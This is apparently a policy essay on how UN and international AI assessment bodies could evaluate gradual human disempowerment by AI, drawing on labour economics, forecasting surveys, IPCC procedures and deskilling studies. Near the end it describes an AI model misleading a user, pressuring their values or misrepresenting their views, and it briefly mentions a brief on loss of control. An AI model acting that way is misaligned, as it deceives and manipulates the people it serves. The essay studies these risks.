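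The Panel's main omission is institutions' dependence on people. Most of the links it draws involve someone powerful acting on everyone else, as when a company captures a regulator, a government influences what a model writes, or a campaign deceives voters. Kulveit and colleagues are at least as interested in what powerful institutions stop doing once they no longer need people. A government that no longer needs its citizens could neglect them even if no company had lobbied it and it censored no one.

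The Panel also treats the links separately. It recognises a feedback loop in the technology itself, where AI helps write the code for better AI, but it does not consider a similar loop between companies and governments. This is probably partly because the members organised their findings into seven domains and had little time to connect them.

The Panel leaves out the loop, which makes its remedies look more dependable than they may be. It looks to governments for labour-market institutions, oversight of AI companies and rules for systems designed to persuade people. It also warns that companies may capture regulators and that states have growing reasons to influence what AI models write. It does not consider whether the governments in these warnings are the ones that would have to provide the remedies.

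### What the Panel says nobody knows

Near the end of the report, the Panel gives seven examples of areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including the effect of AI on individuals and groups. It writes that how people's individual interactions with AI lead to outcomes such as epistemic erosion, civic participation and social cohesion "remains poorly understood". Researchers have measured how much people use AI, documented harms and written case studies, but the Panel calls these snapshots that do not capture "the cumulative trajectory".

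This passage may be the most useful in the report for anyone interested in slow harms. Researchers who have only snapshots could miss a gradual change already under way, so the lack of evidence for one is not very reassuring. The passage also gives researchers some idea of what data to collect, which makes it more helpful than the phrase "highly speculative" in the 2026 Report.

But the Panel starts from individuals, as Bengio and colleagues did, so a funding agency that followed its list would have no particular reason to study how governments treat people who pay little tax. The entry on labour markets would not help much, since it concerns whether AI will create enough good jobs and whether young workers will lose out. The Panel raised the question about labour taxes in its section on the economy but did not include it in the final list.

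The Panel's membership may partly explain this. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its members' fields as including technical and applied AI, safety and infrastructure, and AI policy, ethics and impact. It does not name economics or political science, the two subjects most relevant to whether institutions neglect people they do not need.

### What the military exclusion removes

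The Panel left out lethal autonomous weapons because its mandate covers only "the non-military domain". It also regards the malicious use of chemical and biological technology as outside its mandate to the extent that this is a military matter.

This removes part of the argument about states. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly, a historical sociologist who held that states became more responsive because they relied on their people for resources and military service. A state that needed to recruit a motivated army from the general population had a reason to educate its people and extend their political rights. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders, and a government that badly harms the communities they come from risks a coup. If autonomous weapons and AI surveillance took over their work, a government would need fewer people to cooperate when it used force and would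 have less to fear from protests.

The exclusion does not cover police forces or civilian intelligence services, which are not military, and the Panel already discusses surveillance. It writes that AI allows governments and businesses to monitor whole populations and increases their control over society, but it mainly discusses the consequences for privacy. It could have asked whether a government with these tools needs fewer police officers, and so worries less about officers who might refuse an order. The boundary between military and civilian uses would be hard to apply in practice, since some countries have police forces with military status, and armies and police forces can use the same drones.

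The Panel could presumably also summarise historical research on conscription and voting rights, because none of it concerns military AI. But it could not report whether armies are replacing soldiers with machines, which readers would need to know to judge how far the history still applies. Kulveit and colleagues also name military advantage as one reason for governments to adopt AI early and aggressively, and even a thorough report from the Panel would have to leave that reason out.

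### How the subject could enter the Panel's work

In July the Panel named possible subjects for its thematic briefs, including the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance instruments, and the use of AI in space, quantum technology, financial markets, and legal and judicial systems. The last two overlap with gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that financial markets could become too fast for people to take part in, and that AI could draft laws, interpret them and even decide cases, until citizens could not follow the law without help from AI. The Panel's mandate would allow it to cover this legal risk in a brief on courts, though a brief that dealt only with accuracy and bias would miss it.

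The Panel has since published briefs on other subjects. It announced the first, on the break-in at Hugging Face, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The Panel defined loss of control as when people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". Like the Report's definition, this one excludes much of what Kulveit and colleagues describe, since people can lose influence to AI that obeys its owners.

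The Panel's handling of uncertainty in that brief is more promising. The Panel separated what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable AI agents. It neither predicted a severe loss of control nor treated the uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable. It could approach gradual disempowerment in the same way, by setting out what researchers know about wages, taxes and government behaviour, and then separately discussing what might follow if AI replaced most human work.

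However, that brief was prompted by an incident, and a slow harm may never produce an incident. A later brief on capacity-building is a better precedent. According to the UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, posted on 20 November 2026, the Panel found that countries have several ways to build the capacity to benefit from AI and need not develop leading models themselves. The brief addresses a long-standing concern of developing countries rather than a sudden event. The Panel named neither loss of control nor capacity-building among its subjects in July, so its plans evidently leave room for others.

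Governments could also ask the Panel to cover gradual disempowerment. The Panel has promised to take account of the outcomes of the Global Dialogue, and it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". The next Dialogue will meet in New York in May 2027, according to Fudan University. The United Nations expects the Panel's first comprehensive report that year. A request made at the Dialogue might come too late for the report but could still lead to a brief.

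Governments may be reluctant to ask whether they will neglect their own citizens. According to UN News' *‘The science is here’*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in July that if AI keeps developing without common rules, governments and people will lose influence over what happens. He treated governments and people as being on the same side, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would stay on the same side.

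A request about public finances would probably be easier to make. Finance ministries already have reason to worry about revenue from wage taxes, and the Panel has suggested that the question may need deeper study. To extend such a study to gradual disempowerment, the Panel would only have to ask how governments have treated their citizens when most government revenue came from other sources.

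## Whether experts and governments can agree on diffuse harms

If either body took up gradual disempowerment, its experts could find it harder to agree on what to write than they would on most subjects, because nobody can point to a specific victim or date. Experts can look at the same figures on jobs or public opinion and see different causes, and some governments would not welcome the conclusion. Whether such a claim is published, and in what words, depends a good deal on who settles disputes. The IPCC, the Report and the UN Panel each settle them differently.

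### How each procedure treats a disputed claim

The IPCC's procedure is the longest. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau chooses authors from the nominees for their expertise and a balance of regions, disciplines and genders. Other experts comment on the authors' first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. Bommasani explains that the authors settle their differences through repeated discussion instead of voting, and that the text may describe rival interpretations where they cannot agree. Finally, government delegates meet, with authors in the room, and approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. They work by consensus, so a few determined governments can hold up a sentence until somebody rewords or removes it. The authors can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters, but they cannot make the delegates keep a sentence. Governments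 accept the long chapters as a whole.

A disputed claim can therefore disappear from the summary but remain in a chapter that far fewer people read. Every government present has consented to the claims that stay in the summary, which makes them unusually hard to dismiss later.

The Report's writers and Chair make the final decisions after review, so they can keep a disputed claim if they think the evidence supports it. They often describe both sides of a dispute, as they did with economists' views on future wages. But Bengio and colleagues state that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair or of any individual writer or adviser. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and readers cannot tell how many of them agree with a particular sentence.

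In the United Nations report, the Panel's 40 members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably meaning "unanimous") with the findings. This lets them include a claim that a few members reject, without softening the wording until everyone accepts it. But they publish no record of who disagreed or about what, so readers can't tell a finding that 39 members support from one that 25 support.

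Suppose someone proposed the sentence "Governments that do not depend on taxing their citizens tend to be less responsive to them." At an IPCC-style meeting, delegates from oil-exporting countries might object, and the sentence could end up in a chapter. The Report's writers could print it if they found the research convincing. Saudi Arabia has a nominee on the Report's advisory panel, who could comment on the sentence but not remove it. On the UN Panel, the sentence would need broad support from a group made up largely of AI specialists, and it could fail because many of them might not know the research well enough to judge it.

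### Calibrated language

Besides these procedures for deciding who chooses the wording, the IPCC restricts the terms its authors may use to describe how sure they are. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a common system, partly because the IPCC's working groups had used the earlier scales inconsistently.

Authors first judge the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then judge the agreement as low, medium or high. The two judgements form a grid of nine cells. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and increases with stronger evidence and greater agreement. Two teams could give the same cell different levels of confidence if they explained why.

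Distinguishing evidence from agreement is useful because experts can agree about something nobody has studied much, or disagree about something with plenty of data.

If the authors have high or very high confidence and enough information to estimate a probability, they can use a second scale.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
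| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". Authors who do not know how likely something is must use the terms for evidence and agreement instead of "about as likely as not".

Some of the rules suit slow harms well. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to assign no level of confidence when nobody can measure something or when experts understand little of what drives it. Authors should instead give the terms for evidence and agreement, then explain the main factors and the indicators to watch. If change could go in either direction, they should describe what would cause each. When one finding depends on another, they should grade the cause and the effect separately. An assessment body could, for example, express some confidence that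 wages would fall steeply if AI did nearly all work more cheaply than people, and much less confidence that AI will ever do so. The phrase "highly speculative" in the 2026 Report merges such judgements into one.

The system is weaker in this field because somebody has to decide whose agreement counts. Climate scientists largely know who the other experts in their field are. For gradual disempowerment, the relevant experts might be AI researchers, labour economists or historians of the state, and each group could agree internally while disagreeing with the others. The IPCC has had a milder version of this problem. In its 2007 assessment, the working group on limiting climate change, which relies heavily on the social sciences, used only the terms for evidence and agreement, not the numerical scale.

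### Three claims about AI, graded

The grades below are the author's own and illustrate how the system works. Neither the Report nor the UN Panel has issued them, and a team of specialists might well assign different ones.

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has reduced the hiring of early-career workers | Medium | Low | Low |
| AI is persuading people on a large scale outside experiments | Limited | Medium | Low |
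| AI has reduced citizens' influence over governments | Limited | Low | None assigned |

The claim about hiring has the best supporting data. Several large studies have found that young workers in jobs exposed to AI are falling behind. The claim would deserve a much better grade if it were only about that pattern, but researchers disagree about whether AI is the cause.

The stronger claim about persuasion is that AI has changed the minds of millions of people. Experiments show fairly convincingly that a conversation with an AI model can change what a person thinks. The United Nations report adds that developers can train even small, freely available models to persuade as well as the leading ones, so almost anyone could try this on a large audience. None of this proves that AI has persuaded people on that scale, and the best-known real cases are contested. Researchers counted 82 deepfakes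 of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024, but the count doesn't measure how many voters believed them. Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election over digital interference, but the role of the platform's algorithms is still in legal dispute.

The claim about citizens' influence has no confidence level because there is no agreed way to measure that influence or AI's effect on it. AI could increase people's influence by helping them understand a bill, write to an official or organise a campaign, and a balanced entry would describe that possibility as well as the possibility that AI reduces it.

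A minister could misread a blank grade as "nothing to worry about", although the IPCC's rules do not treat confidence as a probability, and a claim with little evidence may still be true. But those rules would require the body to write down what drives the risk and what to watch for. Gradual disempowerment would then have its own entry in each edition, which it has never had from either body.

### The dispute over young workers

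The disagreement about hiring concerns a diffuse harm for which researchers have millions of payroll records. The UN Panel contrasted a relative fall in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI with Danish data showing almost no effect. The American researchers updated their study in August 2026, and a Danish paper from March 2026 suggests the two countries differ less than the Panel's contrast implies.

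*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the same calculation gave 15%.

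Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Employers were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, not dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to assist their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these descriptive facts, not proof that AI is responsible, and one of their tests shows why. Before any adjustment, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations had fallen by about 18% relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed that figure. Adjusting for interest rates, remote work and the share of graduates together reduced it to about 5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and most of that reduction came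 from the share of graduates.

One possible explanation is that the market for young graduates has weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, and exposed jobs happen to employ many graduates. Another is that AI is best at the formal, written-down knowledge that universities teach. If so, graduates' education is what makes them vulnerable to AI, and adjusting for it removes the effect that the researchers want to measure. More payroll data of the same kind won't show which explanation is right. The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms, and the gap is smaller in national surveys.

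*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses Danish data that show which employers had adopted AI, information the American researchers lacked. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared people and workplaces that used chatbots with similar ones that did not, before and after ChatGPT. Two years on, they could rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2%.

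Humlum and Vestergaard also found the same decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations that researchers had reported in America, but it was no worse at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. The two studies therefore report largely the same trend among young workers but differ on its cause. The UN Panel had described the evidence as dependent on institutions, but Humlum and Vestergaard note that hiring and firing costs Danish firms little, much as in the United States, so protective labour laws are not an obvious explanation.

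The Danish result is the better test of whether AI caused the decline, but it is not decisive. Its records stop in December 2024, when AI agents were much less capable, and the American gap has widened since. Comparing adopters with non-adopters would also miss cases where AI reduces the hiring of young people at firms that don't use it. Such a firm might stop recruiting trainees because it expects to buy AI next year, or because a competitor that already has AI is taking its customers.

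Entry-level hiring matters more to gradual disempowerment than its small share of total employment suggests. Kulveit and colleagues expect human skill to decline early, as firms stop paying to train people for work that AI may soon do. The start of that process would look roughly like a fall in entry-level hiring while experienced staff keep their jobs, but so would an ordinary hiring slump, which hurts people who do not yet have a job. Some new work also appeared in Denmark, where about 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the tools had taken on new tasks because of them, such as checking what the AI produced.

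### What forecasters disagree about

Experts also disagree about the future. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they disagree mostly about AI itself, with optimists and pessimists expecting different kinds of AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, which has the same title, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026.

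Participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and gave a probability for each. Economists gave an average probability of 14% to the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Participants then made an overall forecast for the economy, taking all their expectations into account, and a separate forecast assuming each scenario had come true. On the main questions, they gave low, middle and high estimates for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario.

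This design allowed Karger and colleagues to divide up the total spread of the forecasts. For an outcome Y, such as the share of adults in the labour force, and a scenario S, the standard formula is:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

The first term is the spread that remains inside a scenario, when everyone assumes the same AI progress. The second is the spread that comes from not knowing which scenario will happen. Each term then splits again, into the uncertainty of individual forecasters and the differences between forecasters. Adding up the uncertainty of individuals gives these results for the economists:

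| Forecast | Individuals' own uncertainty | Disagreement within a scenario | Disagreement between scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 83.6% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 88.2% | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 60.2% | 39.7% | 0.2% |
| Wealth share of the richest tenth, 2050 | 80.8% | 19.0% | 0.1% |

Hardly any of the economists' disagreement was about how fast AI would improve. Economists who assumed the same AI capabilities disagreed about how quickly firms would adopt AI, whether new jobs would replace old ones and how governments would react. The UN Panel mentioned this finding in a footnote. It did not mention that about 80% of the overall spread in forecasts came from individual economists being very unsure of their own answers, rather than from disagreement between them. They disagreed most about labour force participation in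 2050, the forecast most closely related to gradual disempowerment.

There are two reasons to interpret the survey's results cautiously. Its scenarios combined progress in software with progress in robotics, so two people could have imagined rather different machines under the same label, and some apparent disagreement about economics may have been disagreement about AI. The survey also displayed historical figures prominently, which may have kept the forecasts close to past experience.

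Still, the result suggests that better evidence about what AI can do, which is the Report's specialty, would do little to help economists agree. They would need to know more about how employers and governments behave once they have the technology, a subject to which the 2026 edition gives much less space.

The forecasts are also evidence against the more extreme versions of the hypothesis. Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected labour to receive 45% of US output in 2050, down from about 55% in 2025, and AI experts expected 40%. Those would be very large falls, but people would still earn a great deal by working. Nobody asked the participants whether governments would then listen to citizens less.

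### Whether consensus weakens findings

If experts are this unsure, the need to agree might push them towards the mildest statement that everyone can accept. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes, Jessica O'Reilly and Michael Oppenheimer made a similar argument about climate science in 2013. They compared earlier predictions with later observations and concluded that scientists, particularly IPCC authors, had underestimated several important changes. They called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and attributed it to scientific norms of restraint and scepticism, and to scientists expecting more blame for a false alarm than for an understatement.

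Their main example is sea level rise. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the last decade of this century. This range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because the IPCC did not think anyone could model it reliably. In its summary, the IPCC mentioned the omission and declined to give an upper limit. But its 2001 report had given a range of 9 to 88 centimetres, so a reader who looked only at the numbers could think the danger had shrunk. By 2013 the IPCC felt able to include an estimate for the ice, and the range rose to 26 to 82 centimetres.

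The scientists made the cautious choice in 2007 before any delegate saw the text, so keeping governments away from the wording, as the Report and the UN Panel do, would not solve the problem. Both bodies could easily repeat it with gradual disempowerment by reporting the effects on employment, which have numbers, and leaving out the unquantified effects on political influence. Readers would then mistake the quantified effects for all of them. The bias is not universal, since the IPCC's projections of average temperature have held up fairly well. Scientists who leave out something they cannot estimate may also be doing so from lack of knowledge rather than timidity.

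Governments weakened the summary of the IPCC's report on limiting emissions when delegates met in Berlin to approve it in April 2014. The draft included figures showing emissions by country income group. Emissions had grown quickly in upper-middle-income countries, which include China. Several governments objected, with negotiations over the Paris climate agreement due to conclude the following year, and the delegates removed the figures from the summary. The figures remained in the full report. Some of the scientists involved thought politics had suppressed plain facts. Others replied that grouping countries is never purely scientific, since a different grouping would have made different countries look responsible.

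Governments sometimes approve uncomfortable statements about power. In December 2024 the almost 150 member governments of IPBES, the biodiversity body, met in Namibia and approved the summary of an assessment of transformative change, meaning deep changes in how societies are organised. The summary names three underlying causes of biodiversity loss: the concentration of power and wealth; people's disconnection from nature and domination over it and over other people; and the priority people give to short-term, material gains. These causes are diffuse and structural, and many of the governments that approved the text presumably benefit from them.

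The difference most likely arose from what each text implied about particular countries. The 2014 figures showed whose emissions were rising, just as governments were about to negotiate who should cut them. The IPBES text blamed no one by name and contained no commitments. Although two cases are limited evidence, they suggest that governments could accept a general statement that AI may weaken the bond between states and citizens, but would strongly oppose a table showing which states had weakened it most.

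A general statement would be worth having, since neither AI body has made one yet, but it might be too vague to use. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors against findings "so general that they lose substantive meaning", and any sentence that 150 governments can all approve runs some risk of that. IPBES also had the advantage that nobody at the meeting seriously doubted that species were declining, so the governments only had to agree on the causes. With gradual disempowerment, governments would also have to agree that there was a loss to explain.

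### Ways to report disagreement

Several researchers think assessment bodies should try less hard to agree and should describe their disagreements better. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues this about forecasts of advanced AI, saying that decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theoretical models or values.

That distinction clarifies much of the dispute about work. Researchers mostly accept the fact that young people in exposed jobs are falling behind. They disagree about the model, meaning what evidence would show that AI was responsible. Some differences are also about values. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, 57% of the public but only 14% of economists supported a government job guarantee, although the two groups had fairly similar forecasts for growth and employment. More evidence about hiring would not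 close that gap, and an assessment body should not try to close it.

Structured expert elicitation is the most developed remedy. Experts answer a precise question alone, then see and discuss one another's reasons and answer again. The private first round matters because groups tend to converge on a view and become too sure of it, which is why Mastrandrea and colleagues suggested that IPCC authors write down their own estimates before any discussion. For gradual disempowerment, the questions should probably be conditional, such as how likely a government would be to cut public services if labour's share of income fell below 40%. A question like this at least lets two experts see where they disagree, whereas asking whether people will lose influence over governments invites a vague answer.

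Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts as one obstacle to modelling AI risks, and they were considering risks much better defined than this one. An average of 40 guesses can be mistaken for a measurement. Asking only the members of the UN Panel would also be a mistake, because few of them study the economy or the state.

Publishing the range of dissent is simpler. For each main finding, the Panel could print how many members agreed, how many disagreed and how many did not feel qualified to judge. The last number would be the most useful for a claim about taxation and democracy, because readers could tell whether the experts had rejected the claim or had not been equipped to assess it. The count could be anonymous, since some members live under governments that might not welcome their answers. The Report's first rules allowed named objections,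 and its writers could bring that practice back for individual findings.

Publishing dissent could also help people who want to delay action. A company or ministry that disliked a finding could quote the three members who rejected it and ignore the 30 who did not, much as the tobacco industry promoted scientists who expressed doubt. Publishing only agreed conclusions would give such people less to quote, but it would also give everyone else less reason to believe that the agreement is real. With a harm this uncertain, a report that showed no disagreement would probably be less credible than one that did.

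The survey of economists and AI experts ran for about four and a half months, so this work would fit within the yearly cycle that both bodies already follow.

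## What would have to be measured, and who holds the data

A yearly report on gradual disempowerment would need something to measure. Early on, ozone scientists had measurements of the ozone overhead going back to the 1920s, and climate scientists had carbon dioxide readings from Hawaii, so people could argue about causes and remedies while accepting the same figures. Human influence over institutions has no agreed unit, and nobody recorded its level before AI arrived.

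Kulveit and colleagues admit that for many of the systems they discuss, "we lack external reference points" for judging how well the system serves people. They suggest tracking several partial measures instead. For the economy, these include labour's share of income, AI's share of GDP (counted separately), the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. For culture, they include how much widely consumed content people still create and how many people have close relationships with AI. For politics, they include the complexity of laws, as a rough guide to whether citizens can understand them, and how much courts, policymakers and security forces rely on AI.

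These are research suggestions without definitions or baselines. An assessment body could use some of them almost immediately because governments already publish the figures, but others would require someone to start collecting data.

### Labour's share of income

Labour's share is the part of national income that people receive for working, and the rest goes to the owners of capital. Most national statistical offices publish the figures needed to calculate it. A falling share could be a sign that firms need people less, which is the first step in the argument about gradual disempowerment.

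The figure has well-known weaknesses. It counts a chief executive's bonus the same way as a cleaner's wages, so it could hold steady while most workers' share of income fell. It can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as weaker competition between firms. A self-employed farmer's earnings combine pay for work with a return on land and tools, and statisticians have to estimate the split. This is a bigger problem in countries where much work is informal. The United Nations report warns that evidence on AI's economic effects already comes mainly from rich countries, large firms and formal jobs.

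A more serious problem is that labour's share might give very little warning. The UN Panel cites a scenario of full automation in which output rises about tenfold while labour's share drops from around 60% towards zero "once automation crosses about 80% of tasks". The scenario comes from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), where AGI means AI that can perform every task people can.

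Korinek and Suh divide all work into very small tasks. Machines can do the simpler ones, and they take over more complex ones as computing improves. The tasks complement one another, so a firm that leaves one undone can't easily compensate by doing more of another. Automation pushes wages up by letting firms use plentiful capital for more tasks, which raises output and makes the remaining human work more valuable. But it also pushes wages down by crowding workers into fewer tasks, which makes labour less scarce. Wages rise while the gain in output is the stronger effect, and fall once too few human tasks remain.

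Their equations imply this formula for labour's share, as long as labour is still scarce:

Labour's share = 1 / [1 + (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ) × (Φ/(1−Φ))^(1/σ)]

Here Φ is the fraction of tasks that machines do, K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. The symbol σ stands for how easily one task can substitute for another. In the example behind the 80% figure, there is ten times as much capital as labour and σ is only 0.2, so the ratio of automated to human tasks enters the formula raised to the fifth power. Korinek and Suh present this example as a graph, and their equations give these values:

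| Tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | Almost 100% |
| 70% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 99% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |
| 88% | 10.7 | 3.4 | 32% |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

In this economy, labour's measured share would fall by only nine percentage points while machines took over the first 80% of tasks, and wages would rise more than sixfold. The share would then fall by another 82 points as machines took over the next 11% of tasks. At that stage labour would no longer be scarce, and a unit of labour would earn the same as a unit of capital. Labour's share would then move towards zero as capital accumulated.

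The 80% figure comes from an example in which workers start with all the income and the amount of capital never changes, so it is not a forecast for a real economy. The threshold depends on the amount of capital. With equal amounts of capital and labour, labour would stop being scarce once machines could do half of all tasks. Korinek and Suh also simulate economies over time, starting from a more realistic labour share of 66% and making substitution between tasks easier. The Panel's sentence appears to combine the two exercises.

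The simulations give another reason not to take much comfort from a flat labour share. They start with machines doing about 61% of tasks. By the same formula, workers would still receive 66% of income with 80% of tasks automated if capital had grown to between six and seven times its starting level. A steady share therefore indicates that investment has kept up with automation, but not how many tasks are left for humans. If those tasks run out, wages collapse no matter how much people have invested.

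In the simulation where full automation takes 20 years, wages grow slightly at first and collapse before the 20 years are up. When full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. Korinek and Suh also consider a government that limits automation to maximise wage growth. In the 20-year scenario, the government would not need to limit automation until about year 14, and until then wages would be roughly the same with or without the policy.

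A fall in labour's share would be hard to interpret too. In one scenario, wages collapse after a burst of automation but start to recover around year nine, because many difficult tasks remain and capital catches up. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek's later account of the same scenarios, notes that wages can decline even if full automation never arrives. Wages could also rise forever if enough work stays too complex for machines, or if societies reserve enough jobs, such as judge and priest, for people. A flat labour share today is compatible with all these outcomes.

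To tell them apart, a panel would need to know what fraction of tasks machines can do, and nobody measures this as the model requires. Researchers often use O*NET, an American database of what each occupation involves, but its tasks are much too broad. For example, it treats teaching economics as a single task, although this involves planning a lecture, preparing slides, answering questions and noticing when students are lost.

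### Taxes on work

Finance ministries know how much they collect from income tax and social contributions. The share of government revenue that comes from people's work is more relevant to the political side of the argument than labour's share of income, because a steady fall in it would mean that governments were depending less on having productive citizens.

Changes in tax policy could easily distort this figure. If a government cut payroll taxes to encourage hiring and raised sales taxes to make up the difference, revenue from work would fall even though the same people were still paying. If it raised tax rates as wages shrank, the figure could stay flat for years while the number of people the government relied on fell. A panel should therefore also report tax rates, the number of people paying and the source of any replacement revenue.

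Even a perfect figure would measure only dependence, not whether a government had begun to neglect its citizens. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a healthy democracy, perhaps partly because its institutions were strong before it found oil. A panel would have to compare changes in revenue with changes in what governments do, such as how much they spend on education and whether they respect election results. Political scientists already rate countries' democratic institutions every year, largely by asking experts, but those ratings might miss a country where elections continued while officials increasingly ignored the public between them.

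### Decisions that people hand over to AI

The share of important decisions that AI makes would be a more direct measure of influence, but no statistical office publishes it. One difficulty is deciding how much each decision should count. If all decisions counted equally, a bank would look almost fully automated, and would have looked that way long before ChatGPT, because its software might approve a million card payments in a day while its board approves one merger. A panel could weight decisions by the money involved, but that would give little weight to a decision about parole or child custody.

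It is also hard to tell who made a decision. An official who approves every AI recommendation within ten seconds is formally in charge but has little influence over the outcome. The United Nations report notes that nobody has turned human oversight into a measurable requirement. Organisations could record how long staff spend on each case and how often they overrule the system. If staff rarely overrule it, they may have stopped thinking about the cases, or the system may usually be right. A manager could find out which by occasionally inserting a recommendation known to be wrong and checking whether anyone notices.

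Companies' own statements are a poor substitute for such records. The UN Panel warns of "AI washing", in which firms make false or exaggerated claims about their AI, particularly when they publicly attribute layoffs to it. A firm might exaggerate its use of AI to impress investors, but play it down when a customer complains about an automated refusal. It would be better to start with public bodies, because parliaments and auditors can require courts, tax offices and benefits agencies to keep records, and whether the state still responds to people depends heavily on these institutions.

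### Skill without AI

People can take work back from AI only if they still know how to do it, and they need much of the same skill to supervise it. Researchers can test whether people have kept that skill by having them work without the AI. Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors examine the bowel with a camera and software can point out possible growths.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found only one study that directly tested whether their skills declined. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced specialists carried out without AI at four Polish centres, in the three months before and the three months after the centres began using AI routinely. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before the change and 22.4%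 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Nobody assigned the examinations at random, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or the season may have affected the results. A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again, and recorded how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

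| Group | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but after adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting improvement or decline. This trial has weaknesses too. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

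The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. In Poland, the adjusted odds of finding an adenoma after exposure to AI were 0.69 times the odds before, with a confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.89. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the equivalent figure for polyps, not adjusted for patients, was 0.93, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12. A modest decline would fit both results. The Polish centres also kept using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors stopped using it. Doctors may concentrate less when they are used to having help and recover once they know it has gone, but neither study tested that explanation.

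The United Nations report describes a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Those who used an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice than students without AI, but did worse in a later assessment. A tutoring system that gave guided hints improved practice results by 127% and reduced the shortfall in the later assessment. The design of the tool evidently affects how much people learn, so a panel could not infer a loss of skill just from the number of people using AI.

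It could instead ask for regular tests of how well people work without AI in a few professions where mistakes are serious and the right answer is known. Colonoscopy suits this because Norway already has a national register of examinations and doctors can count what they find. Nobody has a similar count of good judgements by civil servants or newspaper editors, whose skills are probably more important for holding institutions to account.

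### A study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure disempowerment directly in *Who's in Charge?*. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. The four analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's AI, Claude, using a tool that describes patterns across conversations while protecting users' privacy.

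They defined a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI model might wrongly convince this person that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into caring less about it, or draft a public comment that misrepresents their view.

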